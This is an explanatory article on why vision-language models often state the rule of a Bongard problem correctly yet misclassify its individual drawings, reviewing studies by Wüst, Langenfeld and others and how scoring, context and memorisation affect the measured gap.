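# When vision-language models state the right rule but misclassify the images it covers

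## Stating a rule and applying it: the two abilities and how they are tested

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Most chatbots that accept photographs use one. A VLM can correctly describe what separates two groups of pictures and then put individual pictures in the wrong group.

In *Bongard in Wonderland*, Wüst, Woydt and colleagues (2025) showed Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash a simple puzzle of twelve drawings, with triangles on the left side and quadrilaterals on the right. They asked for the rule three times, and Gemini stated it correctly each time. In a separate test, they showed it the same drawings one by one and asked which of the two shapes each contained. Over three rounds, Gemini got 30 of 36 answers right (83%). The drawings are easy to make out, since they are plain polygons, some in outline and some solid black, according to the On-Line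 Encyclopedia of Bongard Problems' *BP6 Triangle vs. quadrilateral*.

Rule statement is putting into words the rule that a set of examples follows. Rule application is deciding whether a case fits a rule, or producing the output that the rule requires. A model has a statement-application gap when it states the rule correctly but applies it wrongly on the same problem. People rarely distinguish between these abilities in other people, because someone who says that all the shapes on the left are triangles has presumably looked at the shapes and seen triangles. That assumption can fail for a VLM in several ways. The model might miscount the corners, or count them correctly and mix up the labels. It might also have guessed the rule from the general look of the puzzle without checking any single drawing.

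### How a VLM reads a picture

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and writes its answer one token at a time, predicting each from all the tokens before it. Images must also be turned into vectors, so a typical VLM has a vision encoder and a projector in front of the language model, as *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains.

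The encoder usually cuts the image into small squares, or patches, and turns each patch into a vector. It then runs the vectors through a transformer, the same type of neural network that language models use, so that each vector picks up information about the rest of the image. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) calls the resulting vectors "visual tokens". The projector converts them to the vector size the language model expects. They then go into the model's input alongside the words of the question, and the language model treats them like any other token, at least in the Qwen 2.5 VL models that *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes.

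The image encoder in Google's Gemma 3 models divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 patches, then averages neighbouring patches to get a grid of 16 by 16, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The language model therefore gets 256 visual tokens for the whole image, each covering a square of 56 by 56 pixels. If all twelve drawings of a puzzle share one image, each gets about 21 tokens, whereas a drawing sent as its own image gets all 256. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL instead uses a small network to merge each two-by-two block of visual features into one token, and the number of tokens varies with the image, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

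The language model never receives a list of facts such as "outlined triangle, upper left". If the answer depends on the number of corners, the model has to infer that number from the vectors, which may not preserve it well.

Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, called chain-of-thought reasoning. Since a model predicts each token from everything before it, the steps it has written become part of the input for its final answer. Wüst and colleagues asked for such steps in their prompts. For a whole puzzle, they told the model to describe each drawing in detail before deriving the rule. For a single drawing of a spiral, they told it to think step by step before choosing "clockwise" or "counterclockwise". The answer may still not follow from the written steps, since a model could write "three corners" and then answer "quadrilateral".

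### Bongard problems

The triangle puzzle is number 6 in a collection of 100 by Mikhail Bongard (1924–1971), a Russian computer scientist. Bongard studied physics in Moscow and began using computers to investigate pattern recognition in 1958, according to the biographical page *Mikhail Moiseevich Bongard*. The puzzles come from the appendix of his book on the subject, published in Moscow by Nauka Press in 1967 and in English as *Pattern Recognition* in 1970. Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) made them widely known in the West, as *References for Bongard Problems and Related Topics* notes.

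Each Bongard problem has twelve simple black-and-white pictures, six on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to say in ordinary language what separates the two sides. A concept for one side must hold for all six pictures there and for none on the other side. Some rules are about a single property, such as whether the figures are outlined or solid. Others need counting, such as more solid figures than outlined ones, or a relation between figures, such as a triangle above a circle.

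*Solving Bongard Problems with a Visual Language and Pragmatic Reasoning* (Depeweg, Rothkopf and Jäkel, 2018) describes the puzzles as a form of communication, in which Bongard chose each picture to convey a particular idea and rule out others. In problem 21, every picture on the left contains a small figure, and one of them contains only small figures. Without that picture, a solver might reasonably think that a large figure has to be present too. A good answer is therefore the rule Bongard had in mind, not an accidental difference between the two sides.

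The puzzles are useful for studying the gap because the same twelve pictures can test both abilities. A researcher can show a model all twelve and ask for the rule, then show them one at a time and ask which side's rule each one fits. If the model states the rule correctly but misclassifies the pictures, a harder set of pictures can't explain the difference.

Older computer programs for these puzzles could hardly show a gap between stating a rule and applying it. *A System for Teaching the Classification of Geometric Patterns* (Maksimov, 1975) describes a program that builds a chain of operations, such as tracing a contour or measuring a slope, and runs it on every picture in the puzzle. The program has found a rule when the chain gives 1 for every picture in one class and 0 for every picture in the other. The rule is the procedure that sorts the pictures, so a rule that puts one of them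 in the wrong class cannot count as a solution. The system by Depeweg and colleagues is similar in that each sentence in its formal language is a function that the computer can run on an image to get "true" or "false".

A VLM states its rule in one piece of text and labels a drawing in another, often in a separate conversation, and nothing in the design ensures that the rule and the label agree.

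### Four kinds of test

In the original form of the puzzle, the model gets all twelve drawings and writes a rule for each side in its own words. With no options to choose from, a lucky guess is unlikely, so a right answer is decent evidence that the model can produce the rule for that puzzle. It is much weaker evidence that the model examined every drawing, because the model may have worked out the rule from a few clear ones. It may even have seen the answer before, since Bongard's solutions are on the internet, and Wüst and colleagues accept that the puzzles could be in the training data.

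Free text is also awkward to score, because one rule can be worded many ways. Researchers therefore often use an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether an answer matches the reference answer. Małkiński, Pawlonka and Mańdziuk (2025), in *Reasoning Limitations of Multimodal Large Language Models*, used four models as judges and accepted an answer if at least two approved it. They argue that comparing two sentences is far easier than solving the puzzle. That seems right, but the judge checks only for a match with the reference answer, so it may well reject a different rule that also separates the drawings.

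Having models pick the rule from a list avoids the trouble with wording. Wüst and colleagues gave models either all 100 pairs of rules or just ten, and asked for the number of the correct pair. This is a different task from stating the rule. Maksimov had already argued that in multiple-choice puzzles generally, the solver only has to find the option that meets the conditions and doesn't have to search for the answer a person would find most natural. With ten options, a model can eliminate a rule about spirals because the images contain none, and a random guess is right a tenth of the time. A correct choice shows that the model can recognise the rule among those options, but not that it could come up with the rule itself.

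Małkiński and colleagues cut the list down to a single rule and asked whether it was correct for the puzzle. A model that always answers "yes" would get every true rule right, so they also asked about false rules, taken from the puzzle twenty places later in the collection.

In classification by a given rule, the experimenter names both concepts, shows one drawing and asks which concept fits. Gemini partly failed this test with the triangles. Because the model doesn't have to discover the rule, a wrong label points to trouble with seeing the drawing, connecting the rule to it or giving the answer, but doesn't show which. One right label is even weaker evidence, because a random guess is right half the time. A solver can also get the labels right for the wrong reason. Depeweg and colleagues ran a standard decision-tree algorithm on problem 71, where the rule depends on figures inside figures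 inside other figures. The algorithm separated the two sides using small accidental differences in the length of the outlines.

Showing a drawing alone also removes its context. Linhares (2000), in *A glimpse at the metaphysics of Bongard problems*, argued that the same drawing can need different descriptions in different puzzles. A triangle is one object in problem 6, but in problem 91 the solver has to treat it as three line segments. Maksimov noted that the meanings of "big" and "small" also change from one puzzle to the next. If a model sees one medium-sized circle and has to call it large or small, a wrong answer might be due more to the test than to the model.

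Two problems with the same rule can require different things of the viewer. Problems 6 and 96 both separate triangles from quadrilaterals, but the concepts listed for problem 96 in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Bongard Problems' *BP96 Triangles vs. quadrangles* include "imagined shape", which suggests that the viewer has to fill in the figure mentally. A model could therefore do well on problem 6 and badly on problem 96 even if it handles the rule equally well in both.

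In one version of the classification task, Małkiński and colleagues did not give the model the rule. They removed one drawing from each side of a puzzle, shuffled the two, and asked the model to assign each to the side it came from. This tests finding the rule and applying it together, so a failure is evidence of a statement-application gap only if the model can also state the rule for that puzzle.

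Finally, a model can apply a rule by producing a new instance. The best-known example is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how each input grid turns into its output, and then fills in the output for a new input. Małkiński and colleagues suggest that this may be harder than choosing among given answers, because it is open-ended. A model is very unlikely to guess a whole grid correctly, so a correct grid is strong evidence that it applied the rule, although it doesn't show that the model could put the rule into words. An incorrect grid is harder to interpret, because the model may have the right procedure and still misplace one cell while writing out a large grid.

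### Measuring the gap

Measuring the gap requires comparing the model's two results on the same problem. The conditional failure rate, P(application wrong | rule correct), measures this gap as the share of application questions the model answers wrongly among those where it stated the rule correctly.

Suppose Model A answers 100 application questions and also tries to state the rule behind each one. The numbers are invented.

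| Model A | Application right | Application wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule right | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Rule wrong | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The conditional failure rate uses only the "rule right" row. Model A stated the correct rule for 60 questions and got 6 of them wrong, so its rate is 6/60, or 10%.

| Model B | Application right | Application wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
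| Rule right | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Rule wrong | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Model B makes mistakes in 24 of the 60 cases where it states the rule correctly (40%), but in only 6 of the 40 where it states the rule incorrectly (15%). That would be a reason to suspect that its labels do not come from its stated rule at all. Both models state the rule correctly 60% of the time and apply it correctly 70% of the time, so someone who saw only those two accuracies would think the models behave alike.

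The two accuracies limit what the conditional failure rate can be. If r is the share of questions with the rule right and a is the share with the application right, the rate must lie between max(0, r − a)/r and min(r, 1 − a)/r. For the two models above, that allows anything from 0% to 50%. The lower limit is above zero only when a model states rules correctly more often than it applies them correctly. With r = 0.9 and a = 0.7, for example, at least 0.2/0.9, or about 22%, of the applications under a correct rule must fail. The overall accuracies can therefore sometimes show that a gap exists, but measuring its size requires the paired results.

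The rate also depends on what counts as one application question. Gemini's answers on the triangle puzzle give 6 failures out of 36, or about 17%, if each answer about a drawing counts separately. Counting whole puzzles and requiring all twelve drawings to be classified correctly can make the same model's failure rate much higher, because one wrong answer fails the whole puzzle.

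## The Bongard problem experiment: right rules, wrong classifications

At ICML 2025, Wüst and colleagues presented the most detailed measurement of the gap between stating and applying rules on Bongard problems. They gave eight vision-language models all 100 of Bongard's original problems. The models had to state each problem's rule, classify its drawings by the true rule, and brainstorm possible rules.

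All eight models date from 2024. Five were commercial: OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The other three were open models: Qwen2-VL, LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL 2.5, in versions with 72 to 78 billion parameters. Only o1 was trained to reason at length before answering.

### The three tasks

In the rule-stating task, the model saw one image containing all twelve drawings and made three attempts at every problem.

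GPT-4o judged each answer by comparing it with a published list of solutions, and its prompt included five sample judgements. In one sample, "square top" and "square bottom" count as a correct answer to a puzzle about whether a square is above or below a circle. In another, "circle" and "non-circle" count as a wrong answer to a puzzle about circles and triangles, so a model had to get both sides right. Two experts independently graded 696 answers from models and people, and GPT-4o's grades matched theirs 91% of the time.

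The classification task tested whether the models could apply a rule. For each problem, a language model wrote a question that named the two true concepts and asked which one an image showed. The eight models then answered that question for one drawing at a time, three times per drawing, except for o1, which answered once per drawing.

Wüst and colleagues counted a problem as solved only if the model classified each of its twelve drawings correctly in at least two of three attempts. A model that guessed at random would solve about one problem in 4,096.

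In the brainstorming task, the model wrote 20 different pairs of rules for a problem in a single answer, with instructions not to say which pair seemed most likely. It passed if any of the 20 matched the true rule. This is easier than the rule-stating task, because a model can list the right rule without recognising that it is right.

Wüst and colleagues also recruited 30 people through Prolific, a website for online studies, and asked them to state the rules of problems 2 to 100. Twenty finished all three sessions with usable answers. The participants only stated rules, so the experiment has no human score for classifying single drawings by a given rule.

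### Results on each task

The table gives the number of problems, out of 100, that each model got right. The rule-stating scores are averages over the three attempts.

| Model | Stated the rule | Classified all twelve drawings | Had the rule among 20 hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 43 | 24 | 72 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 22 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 24 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25 | 30 | 46 |
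| InternVL 2.5 | 16 | 16 | 49 |
| Qwen2-VL | 14 | 20 | 41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8 | 22 | 42 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 7 | 15 | 32 |

o1 was well ahead of the other models at stating rules, but it did no better than GPT-4o at classification. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest classification score of any model, at 30 problems.

The comparison is a little unfair to o1, because it gave only one answer per drawing. A single slip could fail a problem that another model would have passed by getting two answers out of three right. But even on individual drawings, o1 was hardly more accurate than GPT-4o, despite finding far more rules. Averaging the published accuracies over all 100 problems gives 77% for o1, 77% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 76% for GPT-4o.

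Every model did better at brainstorming than at stating the rule. LLaVA-OneVision listed the correct rule for 32 problems but stated it in at least two of three attempts for only 5. Some of that difference must come from having 20 guesses instead of one. Having options also helped, since o1 picked the right pair of rules for 91 problems when the prompt offered ten pairs.

The 20 people stated the rule for 47 of their 99 problems on average, and the best stated it for 68. The average probably underestimates what people can do. Participants gave up on a problem after 49 seconds on average and solved only 20 of the first 49 problems they saw. In an earlier laboratory study by Depeweg and colleagues, five people who could skip a problem only after two minutes solved 42 of the same 49.

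Problem difficulty also differed between people and models. On rules about spatial relations, such as which of two figures is on top, people were right 46% of the time and o1 only 17%. On what Wüst and colleagues call concept problems, such as telling convex shapes from concave ones, o1 was right 77% of the time and people 54%. The researchers suggest that some participants may not have known the geometrical ideas involved.

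### Which problems a model could solve but not classify

Wüst and colleagues compared the tasks problem by problem, counting a problem as solved if the model stated its rule in at least two of three attempts. By that count, o1 solved 44 problems instead of 43. They then sorted the overlaps between the tasks into four types.

| Type | States the rule | Classifies all twelve drawings | Has the rule among 20 hypotheses |
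|---|---|---|---|
| I | Yes | Yes | No |
| II | No | Yes | Yes |
| III | Yes | No | Yes |
| IV | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The results for o1 include examples of all four types. Problem 24, where every drawing on the left has a circle and none on the right does, is Type I. The model solved it and classified every drawing correctly, but none of its 20 hypotheses contained the rule. Problem 27, about whether most figures are solid or outlined, is Type II. There o1 listed the correct rule and classified all twelve drawings correctly, but it stated the wrong rule in all three attempts. Problem 47, with a triangle inside a circle on one side and a circle inside a triangle on the other, is Type III because o1 misclassified one drawing. Problem 6, with triangles and quadrilaterals, is Type IV.

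Type III is the statement-application gap. It is better evidence than a correct answer on the rule-stating task alone, because the model gave the right rule in two separate tasks and still misclassified at least one drawing.

| Model | Solved | Type I | Type II | Type III | Type IV | Conditional failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 44 | 2 | 6 | 26 | 14 | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 2 | 6 | 16 | 9 | 65% |
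| GPT-4o | 24 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 9 | 54% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24 | 0 | 9 | 7 | 11 | 54% |
| Qwen2-VL | 15 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 60% |
| InternVL 2.5 | 12 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 58% |

Of the 44 problems that o1 solved, 26 were Type III and only 14 were Type IV. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 16 of 31 solved problems were Type III, and for GPT-4o, 12 of 24. The table leaves out Gemini 1.5 Pro and LLaVA-OneVision because their published type counts add up to more problems than they solved. A separate list in the paper's appendix puts the overlap between solving and classifying at 17 problems for o1, but the type counts give 16.

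The conditional failure rate in the last column is the share of solved problems on which the model failed classification, whether or not it also listed the rule when brainstorming. o1 solved 44 problems and passed classification on 16 of them (Types I and IV), so it failed on 28, or 64%.

The models look more alike by this rate than by their Type III counts. Gemini 2.0 Flash has only 7 Type III problems, but it also solved 6 problems that fit none of the four types because it failed both classification and brainstorming on them. Including those 6, it failed classification on 13 of its 24 solved problems, the same as GPT-4o.

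The models classified better on problems where they stated the right rule. o1 failed classification 86% of the time on the 56 problems it did not solve, compared with 64% on those it solved. For GPT-4o the figures are 83% and 54%, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet 84% and 65%. This differs from the invented Model B, which made more mistakes when its rule was right. The correlation doesn't prove that the models used their rules to classify, because some drawings may be easier to read than others, which would help with both tasks.

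These counts do not distinguish near misses from larger failures. In problem 47, o1 classified 11 of 12 drawings correctly, whereas in some other solved problems it got only 6. How much of the gap comes from this strict scoring is a separate question. The way the drawings were presented in the rule-stating task looks unlikely to explain the gap. When Wüst and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the twelve drawings as separate images in that task, the overlaps changed by no more than one problem.

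### Problems 14, 18, 96 and 8

The gap is clearest in three problems, where o1 always stated the right rule but classified half of the drawings wrongly. In problem 8 it did the reverse.

| Problem | Left side | Right side | o1 stated the rule | o1 classified correctly | People who stated the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Large total line length | Small total line length | 3 of 3 attempts | 6 of 12 drawings | 10 of 20 |
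| 18 | A neck | No neck | 3 of 3 attempts | 6 of 12 drawings | 7 of 20 |
| 96 | Triangles | Quadrilaterals | 3 of 3 attempts | 6 of 12 drawings | 14 of 20 |
| 8 | Figure on the right | Figure on the left | 0 of 3 attempts | 12 of 12 drawings | 18 of 20 |

A model would average six correct answers out of twelve by guessing at random, and would get exactly six by giving the same answer every time, as GPT-4o did with the spirals of problem 16. The published accuracies do not show which of these o1 came closer to doing.

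Problem 14 is the least convincing of the three. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Bongard Problems describes its drawings as one or more connected figures made of lines. It files the rule under "fuzzy" and notes that some sizes would be ambiguous. o1 classified each drawing without any others to compare it with. Still, the drawings alone must carry some information about the answer, because LLaVA-OneVision classified 83% of them correctly without ever stating the rule.

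Problem 18 depends less on comparison, because a viewer can look for a neck, a narrow part between two wider parts, in a single drawing. None of the eight models did well on it, with accuracies from 39% to 61%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest accuracy, although it had stated the rule correctly in two of its three attempts.

Problem 96 has the same rule as problems 6, 10 and 98, so the four differ only in their drawings. Over the four problems, o1 stated the rule correctly in 11 of 12 attempts. Its classifications were much less even:

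| Problem | o1 stated the rule | o1 classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 of 3 attempts | 12 of 12 drawings |
| 10 | 3 of 3 attempts | 10 of 12 drawings |
| 98 | 3 of 3 attempts | 8 of 12 drawings |
| 96 | 3 of 3 attempts | 6 of 12 drawings |

A model that classifies every drawing in problem 6 correctly can evidently tell a triangle from a quadrilateral in some form. Its trouble with problem 96 must have something to do with how those drawings look or how the question described them. It is still odd that o1 could name the shapes when it saw all twelve drawings together. Wüst and colleagues suspect that models infer a likely rule from the whole set without applying it to each drawing.

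In Problem 8, the figures are on the right in one group and on the left in the other. Of the 20 human participants, 18 noticed this, but none of the eight models stated the rule in any of their 24 attempts or included it among their 20 hypotheses. Instead, they described distorted shapes, symmetry and curved lines. Yet when the question named the two positions, seven of the eight models classified every drawing correctly every time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 94% of the time. The models could clearly locate the figures, so their failure was in not generating position as a possible rule.

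Problem 8 does not fit any of the four types, because the correct rule never appeared. It shows that the opposite failure is also possible, where a model classifies the drawings well without finding the rule. If every failure came from poor perception, a model that couldn't find the rule should also have struggled to classify the drawings.

### What newer models do

These eight models are old by the standards of late 2026, and their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The best models now state rules better than people do on at least one new set of problems.

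*BMRS* (2026) introduced 122 Bongard-style problems made from satellite and aerial photographs. The models had to state the rule for each side in their own words. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was right on 89.3% of the problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 86.9%, while 113 people averaged 74.5%. An LLM judge graded the answers. It was right on 93% of a separate set of test answers graded by three experts.

These scores are not directly comparable with o1's 43 out of 100. Photographs allow rules about kinds of object, such as boats versus aircraft, and both people and models found those rules the easiest. People, who had no time limit, also scored much higher than the 47% that Wüst and colleagues measured. An older open model, LLaVA-1.6 7B, solved 13% of the satellite problems but had solved none of Bongard's originals in earlier work.

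But the best open model, Qwen3-VL, reached only 42.6% on the new set, even with the best of several prompting methods for it. Prior exposure to this kind of puzzle may have helped the leading models, since one of ChatGPT's answers mentioned Bongard-HOI, an older set of Bongard-style problems. That would explain some familiarity with the format, but not how the model found rules for newly assembled pictures.

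*BMRS* did not test whether the models could classify single photographs by the rules they had stated. Even a separate classification score could reveal failures to do so. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro stated the right rule for 89.3% of the problems, so if it passed the all-images criterion on a smaller share, it would have to be failing some problems whose rules it got right.

Later test sets mostly don't provide such a comparison. In *RuleForge*, Xu, Wang and Zheng (2026) compared the tasks in the best-known Bongard-style collections. In Bongard's original problems, the solver states a rule in words. In Bongard-LOGO, Bongard-HOI and Bongard-OpenWorld, the solver assigns a new picture to one of the groups, which a model can do correctly without stating a rule.

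Xu and colleagues tested models, including the recent GPT-6-Sol, on their new collection of 108,797 problems, which covers two abilities. In one task, a model has to recognise or explain the rule behind twelve pictures. In the other, it gets a rule in words and writes a program that draws new scenes to fit it. Writing the program applies the rule, but it doesn't involve looking at a picture and deciding whether the rule fits.

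As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a rerun of the single-drawing task on Bongard's original problems with a 2026 model. The closest experiment, in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues, 2026), used GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were both already old when the paper came out.

Langenfeld and colleagues gave each model the true rule and five labelled drawings from each side, then asked it to classify the remaining drawing from each side. They rotated the drawings to test all twelve. GPT-4o was right 77.5% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 83.5%. In a separate task, the models had to state the rule themselves. GPT-4o solved 24 of the 99 problems numbered 2 to 100, and Claude solved 44. An answer counted as correct only if both human raters accepted it.

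GPT-4o's 77.5% is close to the 76% it averaged in the experiment by Wüst and colleagues, where it saw each drawing alone. Labelled examples seem to have made little difference to GPT-4o overall, although they should help with a rule such as "large" by showing what counts as large in that puzzle. The prompts also differed between the two experiments. Both models did best on rules about size, at 93% and 97%, and worst on spatial rules, at 70% and 74%.

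Langenfeld and colleagues also tested whether the models were relying on memorised solutions by swapping the labels of the positive and negative examples. Accuracy barely changed, at 77.1% for GPT-4o and 83.8% for Claude. This makes it unlikely that the models had memorised which side each drawing belongs to, but the rules could still have been in their training data.

The averages do not show how often either model misclassified drawings from problems it had solved. The written rules show some progress on the problems discussed above. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stated the rule for problem 8, which all eight earlier models had missed, and for problem 18. For problem 14 it proposed that the figures on one side enclose an area, and for problem 96 that the lines form a shape pointing to the left. The raters marked both answers wrong.

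## How much of the gap comes from scoring and presentation

o1 failed the classification task on 64% of the problems it had solved. That figure depends on two choices by Wüst and colleagues. They failed a problem if the model got even one of its twelve drawings wrong, and they showed the model each drawing without the other eleven. Either choice could make a model look worse at applying rules than it is.

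### The all-images criterion

If a model classifies each drawing correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all twelve right with probability p^12. That is 54% when p is 0.95 and 28% when p is 0.90, so a model that applies a rule correctly nine times out of ten would still fail most problems. The table also shows how often a model would pass if ten correct drawings out of twelve were enough.

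| Accuracy per drawing | All twelve right | At least ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.02% | 2% |
| 77% | 4% | 45% |
| 90% | 28% | 89% |
| 95% | 54% | 98% |
| 99% | 89% | over 99.9% |

For every model except o1, the criterion was more forgiving, because a drawing counted as correct if the model got it right in at least two of three attempts. If attempts were independent, a model with 90% accuracy would pass 71% of problems under this rule, compared with 28% if it had one attempt per drawing. But the models often repeated their mistakes, and a majority vote can't correct those. In problem 55, where the question is whether a small circle lies to the left or right of a cavity as seen from inside the figure, all eight models misclassified the same three drawings in every attempt.

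Errors also cluster by problem, so p^12 underestimates the pass rate. o1 was right on 77% of all drawings. If its errors were independent, it would pass only 4 or 5 problems out of 100, but it passed 24. A model that classified half of its problems perfectly and guessed on the rest would have 75% accuracy and pass half of the problems. With independent errors, a model with the same accuracy would pass only 3%.

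According to the published accuracies, o1 solved 28 problems that it then failed to classify, and in about half of those it got only one or two drawings wrong. If ten correct drawings counted as a success, its conditional failure rate would fall from 64% to about a third. Counted by drawing, its failure rate was about 15% on the problems it solved, compared with about 28% on the problems it didn't solve.

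A large part of the 64% comes from the strict scoring. The rest is harder to explain by scoring, because o1 got only six to nine drawings right in the other half of those 28 problems. A model with 90% accuracy and independent errors would get six or fewer right in about one in 1,850 problems. o1 got exactly six right in problems 14, 18 and 96, although it had stated the rule in every attempt. Correlated errors would make such scores more common, but if they came from giving the same answer for every drawing, the model still wouldn't be applying the rule.

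### Drawings shown without the rest of the puzzle

A model that sees only one drawing has no standard for applying a rule such as "large versus small". Raghuraman, Harley and Guibas (2023) argue more broadly, in *Cross-Image Context Matters for Bongard Problems*, that context from other images matters. They studied image classifiers that get labelled examples from both sides of a puzzle and must assign a new image to one side. In one puzzle, the concept is "read laptop", and every photograph on both sides contains a laptop. A classifier can tell that the laptop itself is irrelevant only by comparing the whole set.

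Many earlier systems turned each image into a vector separately, so they missed comparisons between images. Raghuraman and colleagues took each number in an image's vector, subtracted its mean over all the labelled examples in that puzzle, and divided by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean removes what the examples have in common. The two steps together raised the accuracy of three simple classifiers by about 5 to 10 percentage points on Bongard-LOGO, a large set of computer-generated drawings.

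On Bongard's own problems, the same step added only 0.3 to 1.3 points, and the best result was about 61%, where guessing gives 50%. The image encoder had been trained on Bongard-LOGO, so it may have represented Bongard's drawings too poorly for context to help. Some of the benefit may also have come from rescaling itself, whichever statistics were used. On Bongard-HOI, which uses photographs of people interacting with objects, one classifier did as well with the mean and standard deviation of the whole training set as with those of the puzzle.

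The argument applies only partly to the test by Wüst and colleagues, because they named both concepts in the question, whereas the classifiers had to work out the concept from the examples. Once a model knows that it has to tell triangles from quadrilaterals, the other drawings shouldn't help it much.

Even some rules about size can be applied to a drawing without seeing the others. In problem 38, the viewer compares a triangle with a circle in the same drawing. Problem 2, about large and small figures, requires some outside standard, but GPT-4o and both Gemini models classified all of its drawings correctly in every attempt. They may have judged each figure's size against the frame. o1 got only nine of the twelve right, although it stated the rule every time.

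Context might matter in a less obvious way for problem 96, where a viewer has to see a triangle in an arrangement of lines. A viewer who sees the drawing among eleven similar ones can tell fairly easily that the arrangement matters. A model that sees only that drawing and has to choose between "triangle" and "quadrilateral" might look for an ordinary outline instead.

The control by Wüst and colleagues, with the twelve drawings as separate images in the rule-stating task, doesn't answer this objection.

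| Model and format | Solved but misclassified | Solved and classified | Classified but not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, combined image | 13 | 11 | 13 |
| GPT-4o, separate images | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, combined image | 20 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, separate images | 20 | 12 | 10 |

The gap hardly changed, but the models saw all twelve drawings in both versions of the rule-stating task and still saw one at a time in the classification task. To test the effect of context, the researchers would have had to show the other drawings during classification.

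Langenfeld and colleagues did show labelled drawings along with the rule, and the added context made little difference to GPT-4o's overall accuracy.

Context may have helped with size, as one would expect. On the six problems about size, GPT-4o scored 84% without context and 93% with it. On spatial rules, it went from 67% to 70%. But the six size problems contain only 72 drawings, so the improvement there is about seven drawings. GPT-4o's published category scores average about 79%, not the reported 77.5%. That average is closer to the overall score of a version that also used generated programs, so the two rows may have been swapped. If they were, the scores with context would be 96% for size and 68% for spatial rules, and the conclusion would be much the same.

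The difference in prompts may also matter. Langenfeld and colleagues told the models to think first but output only "POSITIVE" or "NEGATIVE". This gave GPT-4o less room to write out its reasoning than in the earlier experiment, which could have cancelled some of the benefit of context.

Still, both models made many mistakes even when given the rule and the examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet misclassified 16.5% of the drawings and solved 44 of 99 problems. For the problems it had solved, it could have misclassified anywhere from 0% to about 37% of the drawings, depending on how many of its mistakes fell on those problems.

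A model given labelled examples can classify a drawing without applying the rule, for instance by picking the side whose drawings look most similar. A high score with labelled examples would therefore be weaker evidence that the model applied the rule than the same score without them.

### Memorised solutions

A model that had read Bongard's solutions could recognise a puzzle and recite its rule without examining the drawings. It would then classify badly despite stating the right rule, and this statement-application gap would come mainly from inflated rule-stating scores.

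The label swap by Langenfeld and colleagues hardly changed accuracy, but it doesn't rule out memorisation, because each drawing kept its concept. In problem 6, a triangle was still a triangle after the swap, and the prompt still named both concepts. A model that had memorised which concept goes with which drawing would therefore have done equally well both times. The swap also affected only the classification task, so it doesn't show whether the models recited memorised rules in the rule-stating task, where memorisation would contribute most to a gap.

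Some of the results are hard to explain if the models were reciting every solution from memory. None of the eight models in the earlier experiment stated the rule for problem 8, although its solution was published along with the others. When Wüst and colleagues gave GPT-4o a list of all 100 pairs of rules, it chose the right pair for only 23 problems. A model that knew the solutions by problem number or appearance should have found this easy. The models could still have memorised some solutions, perhaps only those to the best-known puzzles. New drawings for the old rules would be a better test, since the model couldn't have seen the answers for those drawings.

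### Wording, judging and human scores

Wüst and colleagues had a language model write the classification questions from two sample questions and each problem's true pair of concepts. An unclear question could lower every model's score on a problem and make the drawings look harder to read than they are. All eight models scored 50% or less on Problem 61, which may have had an unclear question or may just be hard, and the scores alone can't show which.

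Some failures are unlikely to come from the wording of the question. Problem 1 separates blank pictures from pictures with something in them. o1 stated that rule in all three attempts but classified only eight of the twelve pictures correctly. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified all twelve correctly in every attempt, so the question was clear enough for them.

o1's single attempt per drawing probably cost it some problems. If the other models had needed to be right in all three attempts, GPT-4o would have passed 19 problems instead of 24, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16 instead of 22, and Gemini 2.0 Flash 19 instead of 30. Equal treatment might thus have put o1 slightly ahead of the other models in classification. It would not have removed o1's own gap, though a second and third attempt might have rescued some of the problems where it got a single drawing wrong.

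The LLM judge agreed with the experts 91% of the time, but it could create a false gap by accepting wrong rules. As a rough worst case, suppose it accepted a wrong rule from o1 on nine of the 100 problems, and o1 then misclassified images in all nine. Removing those nine would leave 19 failures among 35 solved problems, or 54%. Judging errors could therefore make the gap look larger, but they are unlikely to account for most of it.

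Human judges disagree about as often. In the experiment by Langenfeld and colleagues, one rater accepted 30 of GPT-4o's 100 rules and the other accepted 34, but both accepted only 25 of the same rules. For problem 47, GPT-4o put the circle inside the triangle instead of the triangle inside the circle, and one rater still accepted the answer.

The classification task used the official rules, regardless of how the model had worded its own. A judge might accept a loosely worded rule that the model would apply differently from Bongard's. Having the model also classify the images by its own wording would show whether this difference matters.

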